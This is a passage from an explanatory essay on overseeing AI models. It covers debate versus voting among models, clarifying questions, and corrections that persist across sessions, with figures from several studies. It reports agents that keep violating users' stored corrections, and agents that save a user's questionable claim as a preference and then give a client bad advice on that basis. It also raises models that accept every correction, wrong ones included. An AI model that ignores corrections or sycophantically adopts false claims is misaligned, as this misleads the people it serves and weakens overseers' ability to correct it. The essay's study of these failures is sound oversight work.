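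The model's accuracy matters as much as careful review. If the model were right 80% of the time, only 4.8% of the answers the same overseer approved would be wrong. To do about as well with the weaker model, the overseer would have to catch almost 99% of its errors.

### How much does debate add to a vote?

Debate between models could help an overseer who can't find a model's errors alone. In the version proposed for oversight, two models argue for different answers and a person or another model judges. Much of the experimental work instead tests multi-agent debate, where models revise their answers together and then vote.

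In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared this kind of debate with a vote on the models' first answers. They used five copies of a model and seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medical questions and everyday reasoning. The table gives average accuracy, and its third column shows the best of nine debate setups.

| Model | One copy alone | Best debate setup | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
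| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Voting therefore accounted for the whole gain, and debate reduced it. For Qwen, however, the gap between the two came entirely from simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and this debate setup scored 76%. Both averaged about 73% on the other six benchmarks. For Llama, voting scored higher even with arithmetic excluded.

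Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose each model gives the right answer with probability $p$, and its current beliefs have a total weight of $S$. It then reads $n$ answers, each of which has the same probability of being right, and adds one unit of weight to every answer it reads. Its expected probability of being right afterwards is

$$\frac{pS + pn}{S+n} = p$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. A particular debate may move toward the truth or away from it, but on average it does neither. In the experiments, the models' average accuracy also stayed roughly flat from round to round.

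The proof assumes that models count answers without judging the arguments for them. If a model can recognize a good argument, models will switch to right answers more often than to wrong ones, and the result no longer holds. Choi and colleagues showed how much this could matter by using the answer key to stop models from abandoning right answers, which raised Qwen's average to between 82% and 84%. When the models favored the majority's answer instead, debate improved to about 75% or 76%, still slightly below a plain vote.

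Later papers mostly accept the proof but try to change the conditions it assumes. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that debate can help if the models start with more varied answers, or if they report higher confidence when they are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains models to judge the arguments they read, so that debate tends to move them toward the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites an earlier proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat voting under different assumptions.

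Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, divide the effect of debate into three parts. Let $H$ be the share of questions where at least one model starts with the right answer but the vote is wrong, and $R$ the share of these that debate rescues. Let $N$ be the share where no model starts with the right answer, and $I$ the share of these where debate finds it anyway. Let $V$ be the share where the vote is right, and $L$ the share of these that debate spoils. Debate's gain over voting is then

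$$HR + NI - VL$$

With Qwen3-4B, debate averaged 74.8% and a vote among 20 answers averaged 71.6%. Most of debate's lead came from 60 questions about morality, on which debate scored 50% and voting 30%. On the other seven sets of questions, debate led by only 0.8 points on average. A smaller and older model, Qwen2.5-3B, gained little from debate.

These results don't show whether debate would help a human judge. A judge doesn't have to count votes, and an opponent's objection might reveal an error the judge would otherwise miss. But a judge can also find a wrong argument persuasive, so debate should outperform a simple vote before anyone relies on it for oversight.

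### Why oversight still needs conversation

An overseer can't put everything in the first message, because people often discover what they want by seeing the model's output. Tang and colleagues classified 27% of the problems they found as misread intent, and in 44% of those the developer had left something important out of the request. One developer asked for pagination and wanted separate pages, but the agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls. Repeating the same request could easily have produced the same design.

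Conversation can reveal such a misunderstanding before the model acts on it. In a small test by Lin and colleagues, models that answered ambiguous requests directly committed to a wrong interpretation in 40% of cases. When the models had to ask first, they never committed to a wrong interpretation, but this is almost guaranteed because a model that asks hasn't committed to anything yet. More usefully, asking first reduced traces of the wrong interpretation in the final answer, and rebuilding the answer after the clarification removed them.

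Developers want this kind of exchange. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% said they watch their agents' output and step in when needed. The same share wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code.

Unlike a stop button, conversation also protects against the overseer's mistakes, because the model can point out, for example, that the overseer has misread a document. Anthropic wants Claude to be able to disagree with a correction through legitimate channels.

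### Making corrections last and checking them

A reviewer that reads only the finished work, in a separate context, can't pick up mistaken assumptions from the conversation that produced it. But when Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed its own work, reviewing in a new conversation was not clearly better than a first review in the original one. A separate context also doesn't make the reviewer independent, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

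**Corrections stored outside the transcript** can survive a restart, but the model may still ignore them. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took corrections from real coding sessions and tested whether six models followed them in later tasks. With no reminder, the models satisfied 31.6% of the checks. A memory system that retrieved old corrections raised this to 42.5%, and putting all the rules in the prompt raised it to 55.0%. The best result, 70.1%, came from rules that stated when they applied and how to check them, with software enforcing those checks as the agent worked.

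The full TellOnce system turns a user's corrections into rules of this kind. In one set of tasks with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol violated 100% of the applicable preferences without memory, 93% with ordinary memory and 39% with TellOnce. It completed the tasks about equally well in all three conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5 still violated 69% of the preferences with TellOnce, so storing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it.

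Saved notes can also preserve an overseer's mistakes. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had simulated users make questionable claims to agents that write their own notes. One user insisted that discarding belongings is never correct. The agent saved this as a preference, and in a new chat it advised a client to catalog every item instead of decluttering. Later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% where it hadn't. Part of that gap may be because agents save the claims they were already inclined to accept. Newer models did better. Averaged over two agent systems, GPT-6 Sol failed in about 14% of runs and GPT-5.5 in about 62%.

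An overseer therefore needs to be able to read and edit what the system has stored. In tests with one model, Mao and colleagues found that editing the note worked better than correcting the agent in conversation. Editing was only a partial fix, reducing failures from 36.3% to 30.3% in one agent system and from 37.9% to 31.6% in the other.

The note should also record how certain a statement is and where it applies. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) found that in two agents' memories, 86% to 100% of the stored proposals that users had never acknowledged appeared as confirmed facts. One agent kept outdated values after 27% to 47% of revisions. The other preserved a proposal's scope in only 4% to 11% of cases. Saving a correction in the overseer's own words, with its date and scope, would avoid some of these errors.

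The overseer can test a correction by giving the system a similar task in a new conversation, with any stored rules in place but no reminder. One success isn't enough, because a system that still makes the mistake 10% of the time will pass five independent retests with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%. Getting that chance below 5% takes 29 retests. The retests should also vary the task, since the system may have learned to handle only the original example.

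Overseers should keep the power to stop and restart a model. The stop control should work through software or permissions, so that it doesn't depend on how the model interprets a message. Before restarting an agent, the overseer has to check what it has already changed, including forms, files and bookings.

A developer who says that a model "accepts correction" could mean that it fixes errors or that it agrees with everyone. To separate the two, the developer can test both right and wrong corrections, score the finished work instead of the reply, and report how often corrections rescue the work and how often they harm it. Zou and colleagues do something similar for agents, using paired runs to count both the tasks that an update saved and the ones it spoiled. The test should also include a fresh attempt with the same information, because without it nobody can tell whether the conversation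 helped.
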